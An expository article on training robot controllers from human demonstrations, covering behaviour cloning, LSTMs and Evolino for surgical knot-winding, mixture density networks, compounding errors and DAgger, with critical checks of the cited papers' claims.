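# Training robots with sequence models: learning from demonstrations and setting goals

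## Robots, demonstrations and sequence models: the background

Robot learning is the part of robotics in which a machine's behaviour comes from data instead of hand-written rules. One way to get the data is for people to choose a task and demonstrate it, often hundreds of times, so that the machine can learn to copy them. Another is to build a machine that chooses what to try next, tries it, and learns from the result. This second approach needs no demonstrations, but the designers still have to decide how the machine chooses, and they may not know in advance what it will attempt.

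The two lines of research share many methods, and some people have worked on both. Jürgen Schmidhuber and Sepp Hochreiter published the LSTM, a widely used recurrent network, in 1997, and Schmidhuber has also argued publicly for machines that set their own goals. The shared methods are easiest to introduce through the example of a robot arm that has to move a cup from a table to a shelf.

### The arm, the cup and the recordings

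At every time step the arm's computer receives an observation, which is the sensor data for that moment. In the experiments in Zhu's *Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation* (2025), an observation consists of camera images, with or without depth, and readings of the robot's joints and gripper. The computer then sends out an action. An action could be a command to each motor, but in Zhu's experiments it specifies how the hand should move in space, and faster, lower-level software turns it into motor signals. For the cup, an action might be "two centimetres up, no rotation, gripper closed", which takes seven numbers: three for the movement, three for the rotation and one for the gripper.

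The controller is the function that turns what the robot senses, and possibly what it has stored from earlier, into its next action. The term for this in most research papers is "policy". The controller is now usually a neural network, whose adjustable parameters are written as θ.

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of observations and actions from a person performing the task. Zhu's operators steered the arm with a SpaceMouse, a desktop joystick that moves in six directions and has buttons for the gripper. As the operator guides the hand to the cup and then up to the shelf, the computer logs each observation and the action that went with it, until the cup is in place and the operator ends the recording. An older method is to take hold of the arm and drag it through the motion, but this tends to put the operator's body in front of the cameras. Filming a person putting a cup away by hand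 is easier still, but the film contains no robot actions to pair with the observations.

For *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) collected 200 demonstrations per task from one experienced operator. For most of their simulated tasks, they collected another 300 per task from six operators of mixed skill. If a robot logs 20 steps a second and putting the cup away takes ten seconds, 200 demonstrations yield 40,000 pairs of observation and action.

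### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to use those pairs is to treat them as an ordinary prediction problem: given the observation, predict what the demonstrator did. This is behaviour cloning. The textbook account in Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, has four steps: collect demonstrations, choose a form for the controller, choose a loss that measures how far its actions lie from the demonstrator's, and adjust the parameters until the loss is small. With the mean squared error, one of the common choices, the loss is

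L(θ) = (1/N) Σ_i ‖π_θ(o_i) − a_i‖²

Here N is the number of recorded pairs, o_i is the observation in pair i, a_i is the action the demonstrator took, and π_θ(o_i) is the controller's action for the same observation. The double bars denote the length of the difference between the two actions. Suppose there are two pairs and only the hand's vertical movement matters. In the first pair, the demonstrator moved up 2 cm and the controller's output is up 1.5 cm. In the second, both actions are down 1 cm. The squared errors are 0.25 and 0, and the loss is their average, 0.125. Squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones that add up to the same total.

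This loss measures how closely the controller agrees with the demonstrator at each step, not whether the cup reaches the shelf. Close agreement often does get the cup there, but Mandlekar and colleagues found that the loss is a poor guide to which version of a controller to keep. They saved many versions during each training run and tested them all in simulation. Choosing the version with the lowest loss on held-out recordings, or the last version saved, gave success rates 10 to 100 per cent lower, in relative terms, than that of the best version.

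### What a camera image leaves out

The formula also assumes that the observation contains enough information to choose the right action. Control engineers distinguish the observation from the state. Gammelli and colleagues define the state as a minimal set of variables that, together with future commands, determines what the system will do next, regardless of its history. Sensors usually provide less than the full state. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a satellite-navigation receiver, which may measure a robot's position but not its heading.

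In the cup example, a camera image can leave out several things the robot needs to know. The gripper may hide the cup just as the fingers close on it. A still picture shows no speed, so a cup that is slipping looks like a cup held firmly. If the job is to put away several cups and the front one blocks the view of the shelf, the picture does not show how many the arm has already placed. Some properties do not show up in any picture. In *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation*, Kroemer, Niekum and Konidaris (2019) give the example of a locked door. A robot can only verify that the door is locked by pulling on it. Whether an opaque cup is full is similarly hidden. Like much of the field, they write the mathematics as if the controller had access to the full state. They acknowledge in a footnote that a partially observable model would describe most robot learning problems more accurately,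 but that such models are uncommon because they are difficult to solve.

Extra sensors supply some of the missing information. Mandlekar and colleagues tested controllers on a real arm that had to move a drink can between bins. The controller with a camera on the robot's wrist succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts (73.3 per cent), and the one without it succeeded in 13 of 30 (43.3 per cent). With so few attempts, the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Cameras show only the present, so a controller that needs to know how many cups went onto the shelf a minute ago also needs some record of the past.

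### Recurrent networks and transformers

A sequence model is a model that reads or produces ordered data, and it gives the controller access to earlier observations. The older of the two main designs is the recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from each step to the next:

h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)

a_t = g(h_t)

The subscript t counts time steps. As before, o_t is the observation and a_t the action. The new symbol, h_t, is the network's hidden state, a list of numbers inside the network that it updates at every step. This is different from the state of the world. The function f combines the previous hidden state with the new observation to produce the new hidden state, and g computes the action from that new hidden state. Training sets the parameters of both functions. While the robot runs, f and g stay fixed and only h changes from step to step.

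The network's memory comes from h, which carries information from one step to the next. Since h_2 = f(h_1, o_2) and h_1 = f(h_0, o_1), the second action depends on both observations, and likewise the five-hundredth can depend on all five hundred. When the gripper hides the cup, h can still hold the cup's last visible position. Whether it does depends on training, because h has a fixed size and any information f does not keep is lost. Mandlekar and colleagues used 400 numbers for h in controllers that received object positions and 1,000 in those that received images. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network whose gated memory cells can hold information over many steps.

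Giving a controller memory can help a lot. Mandlekar and colleagues tested controllers on a simulated task in which one arm fetches a hammer from a closed container and hands it to a second arm, which drops it in a bin. Plain behaviour cloning succeeded in 17.3 per cent of attempts, and behaviour cloning with a recurrent network in 71.3 per cent. For lifting a cube, both reached 100 per cent. The controllers in the hammer task received the exact positions of the objects, so objects hidden from a camera cannot explain the gap. Mandlekar and colleagues point to the demonstrators, whose next move may depend not only on the current observation but also on what they did a moment ago or on the joystick in their hand. A controller without memory cannot reproduce that. The experiment does not separate this cause from others, such as the absence of speeds from the input. Memory did not always help.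 On the hardest task, hanging a tool on a frame, the recurrent version did worse with exact object positions (19.3 against 29.3 per cent) and far better with camera images (67.3 against 20.0 per cent). All these figures come from the best version saved in each training run, so they make every method look better than it typically is.

A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, handles the past differently. It keeps a window of recent inputs and looks back over all of them each time it produces an action:

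a_t = π_θ(o_{t-C}, …, o_{t-1}, o_t)

C is the number of past steps in the window. A mechanism called attention computes how much weight to give each stored input for the current decision, so the controller can use an observation from 40 steps back in its original form, rather than a summary that has been compressed 40 times. But at 20 steps a second, a window of 50 steps covers only two and a half seconds, and if the cup went out of view before that, the controller has no record of where it was.

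A longer window takes more time and memory to process. In *A Large Recurrent Action Model*, Schmied, Adler and colleagues (2024) compared a transformer with two recent recurrent designs, Mamba and xLSTM (an extension of the LSTM). A recurrent network does the same amount of work at every step however long it has been running, while the transformer's work per step grows with the number of inputs it has stored. With a long enough window, the transformer ran out of memory on a data-centre graphics card, but the recurrent networks did not. Schmied and colleagues regard this as decisive for robotics, because drones and industrial arms need 100 to 1,000 commands a second to stay stable, which leaves less than 10 milliseconds for each. That seems too strong as a general claim, because many robots, including Zhu's, run the learned controller slowly and use simpler software beneath it to send the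 fast signals. Gammelli and colleagues, for example, describe a drone whose planner runs at about 10 steps a second above a flight controller that runs at about 200.

To compare the quality of the behaviour, Schmied and colleagues trained all the designs on 432 simulated tasks from six families, some of them video games. At the largest size, xLSTM was ahead in three families and roughly level in the other three. The pattern stayed the same when they removed the target score that their controllers normally receive as an extra input, a change that brings the set-up closer to plain behaviour cloning. Several of the researchers helped to design xLSTM, and they ran no tests on a physical robot, so the result is stronger evidence that recurrent networks remain competitive than that they are better. The researchers recommend transformers for tasks that require exact recall of a particular earlier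 input.

### Imitation learning and reinforcement learning

The methods described so far are forms of imitation learning, which trains a controller from demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a formula that assigns a number, the reward, to each step, and the controller improves by trial and error. Kroemer and colleagues write the aim as maximising the sum of γ^i r_i over time, where r_i is the reward at step i and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. For the cup, the reward could be 1 when the cup stands on the shelf and 0 otherwise. The arm would then have to succeed by chance before it could learn anything, and it might break many cups first. Rewards that give partial credit speed up learning but are hard to write, and a controller can exploit a badly written one, for instance by collecting credit for lifting the cup again and again. *LeRobot*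 (2026), which describes an open-source library for robot learning, presents behaviour cloning as the pragmatic choice on real robots because it needs no reward and reduces risky exploration. The same paper notes the growing use of behaviour cloning in robot foundation models, large networks meant to work across many tasks and robot bodies. In 2021, Mandlekar and colleagues found that their reinforcement learning algorithm learned to lift the cube and move the can but failed on the harder simulated tasks even after substantial tuning, although people could demonstrate all of them. However, imitation requires people to spend time recording demonstrations, and the robot learns to copy a demonstrator's clumsiness. Reinforcement learning can find solutions that no demonstrator showed, and Gammelli and colleagues advise that it may be the better option where a good simulator makes trial and error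 easy and safe.

### A working definition of a goal

We would naturally say the arm's goal is to get the cup onto the shelf. As a working definition, a goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about. The outcome can be a simple fact about the world, which Kroemer and colleagues would write as On(Cup, Shelf) = True. In Zhu's similar example, a mug has to end up on a table mat. Any robot achieves this goal, from any starting arrangement, as long as the two end up in the right relation.

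The word "organised" matters because behaviour also has effects that aren't goals. Putting cups away wears down the rubber on the gripper, but nobody would call that the arm's goal. One rough check is to change the circumstances and see what stays constant. If someone moves the cup and the arm takes a new path to the same shelf, its behaviour looks organised around the shelf. If the arm repeats the old path and misses the cup, it looks more like it is replaying a movement. Gammelli and colleagues describe the same difference with a car that learns to cross a city from an expert's routes. A car that copies the expert's turns fails at a junction the expert never visited, but one that has learned the expert's preference for fast roads with few stop signs can work out its own route.

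Demonstrations leave some doubt about which outcome that is, because many different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Two hundred recordings of a cup being put on a shelf fit the goals "cup on the shelf", "cup off the table" and "do what the operator would do" equally well. The definition will have to be tested later against controllers that only copy and systems that choose their own tasks.

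## How a recurrent network learns a movement from recorded examples

A surgeon working through small incisions, with long instruments and a flat camera image, can need up to three minutes to tie a knot that takes one second by hand. Mayer, Gomez, Schmidhuber and colleagues gave these figures as a reason to automate knot-tying in their 2006 paper, *A System for Robotic Heart Surgery that Learns to Tie Knots*. They trained an LSTM with ten memory cells on 25 recordings of one part of the knot.

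The robot, EndoPAR, was at the Technical University of Munich and had four arms hanging from a frame over the table, three with grippers and one with a stereo camera. An operator steered them with pen-shaped devices that pushed back when the instruments met resistance. To tie a knot, a surgeon first pierces the tissue and feeds the thread to gripper 3, which keeps it taut. Gripper 1 pulls the thread through the puncture and winds it around gripper 2, which holds still. Gripper 2 then takes the other end and pulls it through the loop. The network controlled only gripper 1, and only during the winding. Hand-written programs started and finished the knot.

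### Why one position can need two different movements

At each step, the network received the three coordinates of gripper 1's position and output how far to move along each axis. Mayer and colleagues argue that such a controller needs memory because the same position can require different movements at different times.

A pen drawing a loop might pass through a point P moving right, then curve up and around and pass through P again moving down. The correct step at P, in millimetres, is (0.1, 0) the first time and (0, −0.1) the second. A network without memory receives the same input both times, so it must produce the same output. If it learns by minimising the squared error, its best output is the average, (0.05, −0.05), a diagonal step that matches neither branch. A recurrent network can produce both correct steps because its hidden state can differ between the two visits.

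Mayer and colleagues conclude that it would be "impossible" to teach knot tying to a network without memory. That is true if the path meets itself and position is the only input. But a loop in three dimensions may miss its own path by a few millimetres, and a designer could also add a step counter or the direction of travel to the input. They did not test a memoryless network, so we don't know how well one would have done.

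### Training through time, and why the gradient vanishes

The usual way to train a neural network is gradient descent. For each weight (an adjustable number in the network), the computer calculates how much a slight change in the weight would change the error, then adjusts the weight to reduce the error. In a recurrent network, each weight affects every time step, so the computer has to trace its influence through the whole sequence.

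Backpropagation through time trains a recurrent network by unfolding it. A network that runs for 1,300 steps is equivalent to an ordinary network with 1,300 layers that all share the same weights. The computer runs the recording forward through these layers and compares the outputs with the recorded movements. It then carries the errors backward, layer by layer, and adds up how much each weight contributed to them across all the steps.

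The trouble comes on the way back. Take a network with a single hidden number and the simplest possible update, h_t = w·h_{t-1} + o_t, where w is a weight. If the hidden number had been slightly different k steps ago, the effect on the present would be

∂h_t / ∂h_{t-k} = w^k

With w = 0.9, this factor is 0.35 after ten steps, 0.005 after 50 and about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁰ after 1,300. By then the gradient has vanished, so training can no longer link an error at the end of the loop to its cause at the start. With w = 1.1, the factor grows to more than 10⁵³ after 1,300 steps, which is no more useful. Real networks have many hidden numbers and a squashing function at each step, but they involve the same repeated multiplication. According to Mayer and colleagues, ordinary recurrent networks are only practical to train when fewer than ten past steps are enough to determine the right output.

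### The LSTM cell

The LSTM changes what gets multiplied. Each memory cell holds a number, its state, and three gates control what happens to it. Mayer, Gomez and colleagues (2008), in a longer journal version under the same title, give the equations. In the notation used here, for cell i at time t:

s_i(t) = g_i^in(t) · net_i(t) + g_i^forget(t) · s_i(t−1)

net_i(t) = Σ_j w_ij c_j(t−1) + Σ_k v_ik o_k(t)

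c_i(t) = tanh(g_i^out(t) · s_i(t))

The state is s_i, and c_i is what the cell passes on to the rest of the network. The term net_i is the new information on offer, a weighted sum of all the cells' previous outputs c_j and the current inputs o_k (here the gripper's coordinates). The function tanh squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Each gate is computed from the same ingredients:

g_i(t) = σ(Σ_j w′_ij c_j(t−1) + Σ_k v′_ik o_k(t))

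The function σ maps its input to a value between 0 (closed) and 1 (open), and each gate has its own weights w′ and v′. The input gate controls how much new information enters the state, and the output gate controls how much of the state passes to the rest of the network. The forget gate's name is confusing because the cell keeps its state when this gate is open and loses it when the gate is closed.

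In the example with the crossing path, a cell could start at 0, open its input gate on the first visit to P and store a 1. If the input gate then closes and the forget gate stays at 1, the equation reduces to s_i(t) = s_i(t−1), so the cell still holds the 1 on the second visit. Mayer and colleagues did not report what their ten cells stored.

The same equation explains why the gradient doesn't vanish. Along the cell's own memory, each step multiplies the gradient by the value of the forget gate, so a gate fully open at 1 preserves the gradient over all 1,300 steps. The gate has to stay very close to 1, though. At 0.99, only about two millionths of the gradient remains after 1,300 steps.

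### Evolino: evolve the memory, calculate the output

LSTM cells deal with vanishing gradients, but gradient descent can also get stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights where every small change increases the error even though a much better setting exists elsewhere. In 2005 Schmidhuber, Wierstra and Gomez proposed Evolino, a method that needs no gradient. An evolutionary search finds the weights inside the recurrent part, and a direct calculation supplies the weights that turn the cells' signals into outputs.

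In the knot-winding system, the inner group was much the larger. Each cell had four sets of weights, one for its input and one for each gate, and each set covered the ten cells, the three coordinates and a constant. That makes 56 weights per cell, or 560 for the network. Training then went like this:

1. For each of the ten places in the network, the computer creates a separate population of candidate cells with random weights.
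2. It draws one candidate from each population and assembles them into a network, which has no output weights yet.
3. It runs all 25 recordings through this network and saves the cells' signals at every step. Each cell supplies two numbers, its state and its output, so every step yields a list of 20, written φ(t).
4. It calculates the output weights that best turn these lists into the recorded movements.
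5. It runs the recordings again, this time with outputs, and measures how far the resulting path strays from the recorded one. Every cell that took part gets this score added to its record.
6. In each population, it copies the best quarter of the cells, adds random changes to the copies, and starts again with the new generation.

The calculation in step 4 is linear regression. If d(t) is the recorded movement at time t, the computer looks for the table of weights W that minimises

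Σ_t ‖W φ(t) − d(t)‖²

Because the output is a weighted sum of the signals, with weights W, a formula gives the best W directly, and there are no local minima to get stuck in. If a single signal has values 1 and 2 at two steps and the targets are 2 and 5, the best weight is (1·2 + 2·5) / (1² + 2²) = 2.4. For many signals, the same calculation uses the pseudoinverse. If the lists φ(t) are the rows of a matrix Φ and the targets are the rows of D, the solution is Wᵀ = Φ⁺D, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The pseudoinverse Φ⁺ equals (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ as long as no signal is a weighted sum of the others.

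This makes the evolutionary search easier, because it only has to find cells whose signals the regression can combine usefully, rather than a whole network that produces movements accurate to a fraction of a millimetre.

### Fifty guided steps, then the network's own predictions

Each of the 25 recordings contained about 1,300 positions, one for every 0.1 mm the gripper travelled. The first 50 positions formed a straight line about 5 mm long. During this lead-in, the network received the recorded positions, which gave its memory time to settle from its arbitrary starting values. For the remaining 1,250 or so steps, the computer instead added the network's predicted movement to the previous position and gave the network the result as its next input.

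Making the network continue from its own predictions during training matters because predicting from the true position at every step is much too easy. The network could score well by carrying on in roughly the same direction, since a path barely bends in 0.1 mm, and each new true position would erase its previous mistake. Suppose a network drifts 0.001 mm to the left at every step. If the true position is restored each time, the squared errors over 1,250 steps add up to about 0.001 mm². If the network continues from its own predictions, the drift reaches 1.25 mm by the end, and the squared errors add up to about 650 mm². Only the second kind of training penalises the drift heavily enough to remove it. It also matches what the network has to do on the robot, where there is no recording to correct its position. Plain behaviour cloning lacks this safeguard, and a later section covers the errors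 that accumulate as a result.

The network also worked from its own predictions when running on the robot. It received no camera images or measurements of the thread's tension, so if the thread had slipped off gripper 2, the network would have completed the looping movement without it.

### What the experiments found

Mayer and colleagues trained ten-cell LSTM networks in 20 runs using backpropagation through time and 20 using Evolino. None of the networks trained with backpropagation learned the loops. All 20 Evolino runs produced networks that generated smooth loops, and these networks were usually good enough to use after about 40 of the 60 generations. Computing one such network took around four and a half hours.

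Gradient descent probably failed here more because the networks were very small, the sequences were very long and the training methods dated from 2006 than because of a general weakness in learning by gradients. Mayer and colleagues suggest local minima as a possible cause, but they don't test this or report how large the errors were. Schmidhuber, Wierstra and colleagues (2007) themselves point out that gradient-trained LSTMs had already solved many tasks that earlier recurrent networks could not learn. The recurrent controllers that Mandlekar and colleagues tested in 2021 also learned by gradient descent.

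After a collision check in simulation, the Evolino networks ran on the real robot, inside an artificial rib cage with a model heart. They completed the loop reliably, in 3.4 seconds on average. The whole knot took 25.8 seconds, compared with 33.7 seconds with the hand-programmed controller.

Mayer and colleagues describe the learned loop as almost four times faster than the programmed one, but their totals suggest about 3.3 times. The learned loop took 3.4 seconds and the network saved 7.9 seconds overall, so the programmed loop took 11.3 seconds if the rest of the knot took equally long in both versions. For the factor to be close to four, the rest of the knot would need to have taken about two seconds longer with the network.

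It is also unclear how much of the speed came from learning. The recordings contain one position per 0.1 mm of travel, not one per unit of time, so they don't show how fast the operator moved. The robot fetched a new movement from the network every 7 milliseconds, so its speed depended on this interval and the length of each step. But 1,300 steps at 7 milliseconds each would take 9.1 seconds, not 3.4. Perhaps the network took longer steps than the operator or made a smaller loop, but neither version of the paper explains the difference. The same group had also reported faster execution in *EndoPAR* (2004), where they processed recorded movements and fed them back into the system.

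A stronger reason to use a learned controller would be that it adapts, since the programmed one always repeats the same motion at the same coordinates. For the journal version, Mayer and colleagues ran 20 tests on the robot in which they rotated the straight lead-in by up to 30 degrees. The network still wound clean loops for rotations of up to 20 degrees, so it had learned something more general than a list of positions. By the rough check for a goal in the previous section, its behaviour was organised around the shape of a movement, since nothing in its inputs could have organised it around a tied knot.

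### Did it outperform surgeons?

The reported data do not support the claim, made in both versions of the paper, that the networks that learned from surgeons were able to "outperform them on the real robot". Neither version gives the time a surgeon needed for the loop on this robot or compares the quality of the finished knots. The only measured comparison is with the hand-written program. The three-minute figure for a keyhole knot is an upper limit for surgeons in general and covers a whole knot, while the network wound one loop.

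In the 2006 companion paper *An Instrumentation System with Force Feedback, Automatic Recognition and Skills*, Braun, Mayer and colleagues reported that the fully programmed knot had worked every time so far, and that the version with the learned loop was also very reliable. Earlier attempts with only two arms had often failed because the thread went slack and the loop came off. The third arm, which followed a program, solved that problem, so success depended on much that the network had not learned. Every test took place in a mock-up without living tissue.

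Mayer and colleagues also saw a limit in imitation itself, because the skill of the available experts sets the standard. They proposed reinforcement learning as a way to exceed that standard, but this would first require a simulator that accurately models the physics of thread.

### Surgical robots that learn by imitation today

Current systems work from camera images and cover much more of an operation. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used two controllers. One issues instructions, including corrections, in plain language, and the other turns them into movements. The system carried out steps of a gallbladder removal on eight previously unseen organs outside the body and succeeded on all eight without human help. It was slower than a human surgeon, according to the trade publication Electronics360.

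Suturing remains harder. For *SutureBot* (2025), Haworth, Chen and colleagues recorded 1,890 demonstrations on a practice pad, including 952 of knot tying, and compared four controllers. The best, a fairly small transformer, tied the knot in 9 of 10 trials but completed the whole suture without help in only 3 of 10. With different surgical tools, it tied the knot in 2 of 10. Haworth and colleagues describe the performance as well below that of expert surgeons. A year earlier, a Johns Hopkins press release, which Healthcare in Europe published as *Learning surgery steps*, had claimed that a robot from the same laboratory sutured as skilfully as human doctors. That claim, like the one in 2006, went further than the later measurements supported.

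Robots trained by imitation have also operated on live animals. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of removing the appendix from live rabbits. The trained controller then completed the operation in three of four other rabbits. In the fourth, a safety mechanism stopped the arm before the controller could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week of observation.

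Throughout each operation, the surgeon had to press a key to tell the controller which phase it was in. The controller's observations covered only 0.2 seconds, too little to tell one phase from another. Mayer and colleagues had used memory cells for the same problem. Yee and colleagues had trained a separate network to recognise the phase from recent video, but during the operations it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6 per cent of the time. In their simulator, the robot lifted the appendix safely in 81 per cent of trials when given the correct phase, but in only 31 per cent when given such a network's estimate.

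## When several actions are right, and when small errors add up

Memory helps a controller when its next action should depend on something in the past. The network that wound the surgical knot, for example, needed memory to distinguish its first pass through a point from its second. But sometimes the past doesn't determine which action to take. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup across a table and a vase stands in the way. The operator steers left around the vase in half the recordings and right in the other half, and the recordings look the same until then.

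### Why averaging two good answers gives a bad one

An output of −10 means the hand passes 10 cm to the left of the vase's centre, and +10 means it passes 10 cm to the right. The controller has to output one number, and behaviour cloning with a squared error scores that number against every recording. An output of −10 has an error of 0 on the left-hand recordings and 400 on the right-hand ones, for an average of 200. An output of 0 has an error of 100 on every recording, so training favours it over −10 even though it makes the hand hit the vase.

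The average always gives the lowest squared error, as it did for the pen drawing a loop, so more recordings of the same kind don't help. A lopsided split may not help either. If 80 out of 100 operators go left, the mean is −6, and the hand still hits a vase 16 cm across. The problem occurs mostly at the fork, because once the hand has moved well to one side, its position shows which recordings to follow.

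### Mixture density networks

One remedy is to let the network output a probability distribution over actions. Christopher Bishop described a way to do this, the mixture density network, in 1994. The distribution is a weighted sum of m bell curves, called kernels. For each kernel, the network outputs a weight α_i, a centre μ_i and a width σ_i. If the action is a single number a, and o stands for everything the network has received so far, the probability density is

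p(a | o) = Σ_i α_i(o) g_i(a | o)

g_i(a | o) = 1 / (√(2π) σ_i(o)) · exp(−(a − μ_i(o))² / (2σ_i(o)²))

The weights add up to 1. The loss for a recorded action is

E = −ln p(a | o)

so it is low when the network assigns a high density to what the demonstrator did. With only one kernel of fixed width, minimising this loss is the same as minimising the squared error.

In the vase example, a single kernel does best with a centre of 0 and a width of 10, which gives each recorded action a density of 0.024 and a loss of 3.72. Two kernels of equal weight, with centres at −10 and +10 and widths of 1, give each recorded action a density of 0.2 and a loss of 1.61, so training favours two kernels. The controller acts by drawing a random action from the distribution, so it goes left about half the time and right about half the time. The density at 0 is so small (around 10⁻²²) that it practically never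 drives into the vase.

### A test of memory and mixtures, separately and together

In *From virtual demonstration to real-world manipulation using LSTM and MDN*, Rahmatizadeh, Abolghasemi and colleagues (2018) combined an LSTM with a mixture output. They wanted robots that could help disabled people at home. Recording hundreds of demonstrations there on a real arm would be slow and risky, so one person steered a gripper with a mouse and keyboard in a simulated scene built with a game engine.

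In the first of two tasks, the gripper picked up a small box and put it on a shelf (650 demonstrations). In the second, it pushed a box into a target area and turned it 90 degrees without grasping it (1,614 demonstrations). As with the vase, there can be more than one right action when pushing. To move the box diagonally, the operator can push the short side and then the long side, or the reverse, but the average of the two is a push on the corner.

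Rahmatizadeh and colleagues expanded these data in two ways. They recorded 33 positions a second but trained on about four, so each recording yielded eight sequences at the lower rate. For the shelf task, they also shifted the recordings sideways, since any place on the shelf was acceptable. This gave them 31,200 sequences for the shelf task and 12,912 for pushing.

They then trained four kinds of controller on each task. Each received the poses of the box and the gripper, and its output was the gripper's next pose. The feedforward networks had no memory, and the mixtures had 20 kernels. These are the success rates over 20 simulated trials per task:

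| Controller | Pick and place | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, squared error | 0% | 0% |
| LSTM, squared error | 85% | 0% |
| Feedforward, mixture | 95% | 15% |
| LSTM, mixture | 100% | 95% |

Comparing the two feedforward rows shows the effect of the mixture, which was almost enough for pick-and-place but did little for pushing. Comparing the two squared-error rows shows the effect of memory, although the LSTM also had more adjustable weights. Memory alone brought pick-and-place to 85 per cent success but did nothing for pushing. Pushing needed both, succeeding 95 per cent of the time with the two combined (last row), compared with 15 per cent with the mixture alone and 0 with memory alone.

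Rahmatizadeh and colleagues had expected memory to matter because the robot has to choose one solution and stick to it. A mixture controller draws a new random action at every step, so without memory it might set off towards the short side of the box and then draw an action from the other plan. This explanation fits the results, but they didn't check whether the controllers failed in this way.

With 20 trials, the difference between 95 and 100 per cent is a single success, so it means very little. The much larger differences are unlikely to be luck, but the mixture may have helped for a second reason. If a memoryless controller without randomness outputs the gripper's current pose as its next pose, the gripper stays there forever, because the input never changes. A random draw would get it moving again. Always moving to the centre of the heaviest kernel instead of sampling would have distinguished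 the two explanations, but Rahmatizadeh and colleagues don't report testing this.

They also ran the LSTM with the mixture on a real Baxter arm, without further training. It succeeded in 80 per cent of pick-and-place trials and 60 per cent of pushing trials. The real gripper was a different size, the friction was different, and the arm sometimes blocked the depth camera's view of the box. Pushing depends more on friction, which probably explains why its success rate fell more.

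Mandlekar and colleagues found a similar benefit from mixtures in their 2021 study. When they replaced the mixture output of their recurrent controller with a single action, performance on recordings from several operators fell significantly. The largest drop, 58 per cent in relative terms, was on the task where two arms pass a hammer.

### How one mistake leads to the next

A good operator rarely knocks the cup over, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do with a cup that is lying down. A controller that makes a small mistake can end up in a situation it has no data for, where it is more likely to make another. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the task's length.

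The argument is short. Let ε be the probability of a mistake at each step, measured in situations from the demonstrations, and let T be the number of steps. Until its first mistake, the controller only meets such situations, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε. In the worst case the controller never recovers, and all T − t + 1 steps from then on are wrong. Adding up the possibilities gives

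expected mistakes ≤ εT + ε(T − 1) + … + ε = εT(T + 1)/2

which is never more than εT², the form in which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound.

With an error rate of 1 per cent over 100 steps, we would expect one mistake if mistakes had no consequences. The sum above gives 50.5, and εT² gives 100, which is uninformative because there are only 100 steps. The sum is too high because it ignores that a first mistake can happen only once. An exact calculation for a controller that never recovers gives about 37 mistakes. Ross and colleagues also cite a sequence-prediction example whose formula gives about 29. That formula fits a case where a second mistake cancels the first.

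The quadratic growth is easier to see when mistakes are rare. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, a controller that never recovers makes about 0.5 mistakes in 100 steps and about 2 in 200 steps, so doubling the length quadruples the mistakes.

Mistakes are easier to recover from in many real tasks. A robot can stand a cup back up if it falls over on the table, but not if it smashes on the floor. Ross and colleagues measure this difference with a number u, the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. If the controller's error rate is ε in the situations it gets into, the extra cost is at most uTε. With u = 3, the bound for the example above is three instead of dozens. But a low error rate is hard to achieve in situations that the recordings don't contain.

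The knot-winding network dealt with this by training on its own predictions, which was possible because its next input was just its last position plus its last movement. But a recording of a robot pushing a box doesn't show where the box would have gone if the push had been slightly off.

### DAgger: asking the expert what to do now

Ross and colleagues proposed to let the controller make its mistakes and have the expert label them. Their method is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

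1. Train a controller on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the controller run and record the situations it gets into.
3. For each of these situations, ask the expert for the right action.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new controller on everything so far, and return to step 2.

In early rounds, the expert can take over some of the steps, so that a poor controller doesn't spend all its time in situations a better one would never reach.

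In one test, a human expert demonstrated steering in a racing game whose track floats in space. With plain behaviour cloning, the kart kept falling off the track, and more laps of expert driving didn't reduce the falls because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, which added one lap of data in each of 20 rounds, the kart no longer fell off after 15 rounds.

In the other main test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could see the game's internal state and always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles because no recording showed how to get free. DAgger's later rounds included many of these situations, labeled with the expert's action, and Mario learned to escape them.

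Ross and colleagues also proved that, after enough rounds, at least one of the controllers has a total loss that grows only in proportion to the task's length. This guarantee is useful only if some controller of the chosen type can fit all the collected data well. A bigger problem in practice is that someone has to run a half-trained robot and then supply correct actions for situations in which they were not steering, which is much harder with a robot arm than with a game. Most imitation learning therefore still uses a fixed set of recordings.

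### Recordings that contain mistakes and recoveries

A fixed set of recordings can also teach recovery if the demonstrator makes mistakes and corrects them. Rahmatizadeh and colleagues kept every attempt, including failed grasps, dropped boxes and pushes that went too far. On the real arm, they saw the controller miss the corner of the box, then try again closer to the middle. They concluded that the imperfect demonstrations had taught it to correct itself. This is plausible, but they didn't train a controller on clean demonstrations alone, so we can't tell how much the mistakes helped.

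When a demonstration includes a mistake and a recovery, behaviour cloning copies both. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analysed a way to avoid this. While the expert controls the robot, the computer adds small random disturbances to the commands the robot receives, but records the commands the expert intended. The data then show how to respond when the robot is off course, without including the error as an action to copy. They keep some demonstrations free of noise because the disturbances also shift the robot's path.

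Zhang and colleagues tested this on two simulated walking robots. On the simpler one, with enough noise, it worked about as well as methods that repeatedly return to the expert, such as DAgger. On the humanoid, those methods sometimes did worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that repeatedly returning to the expert is unnecessary in principle, though their proof assumes smooth dynamics and an expert who can recover from small disturbances.

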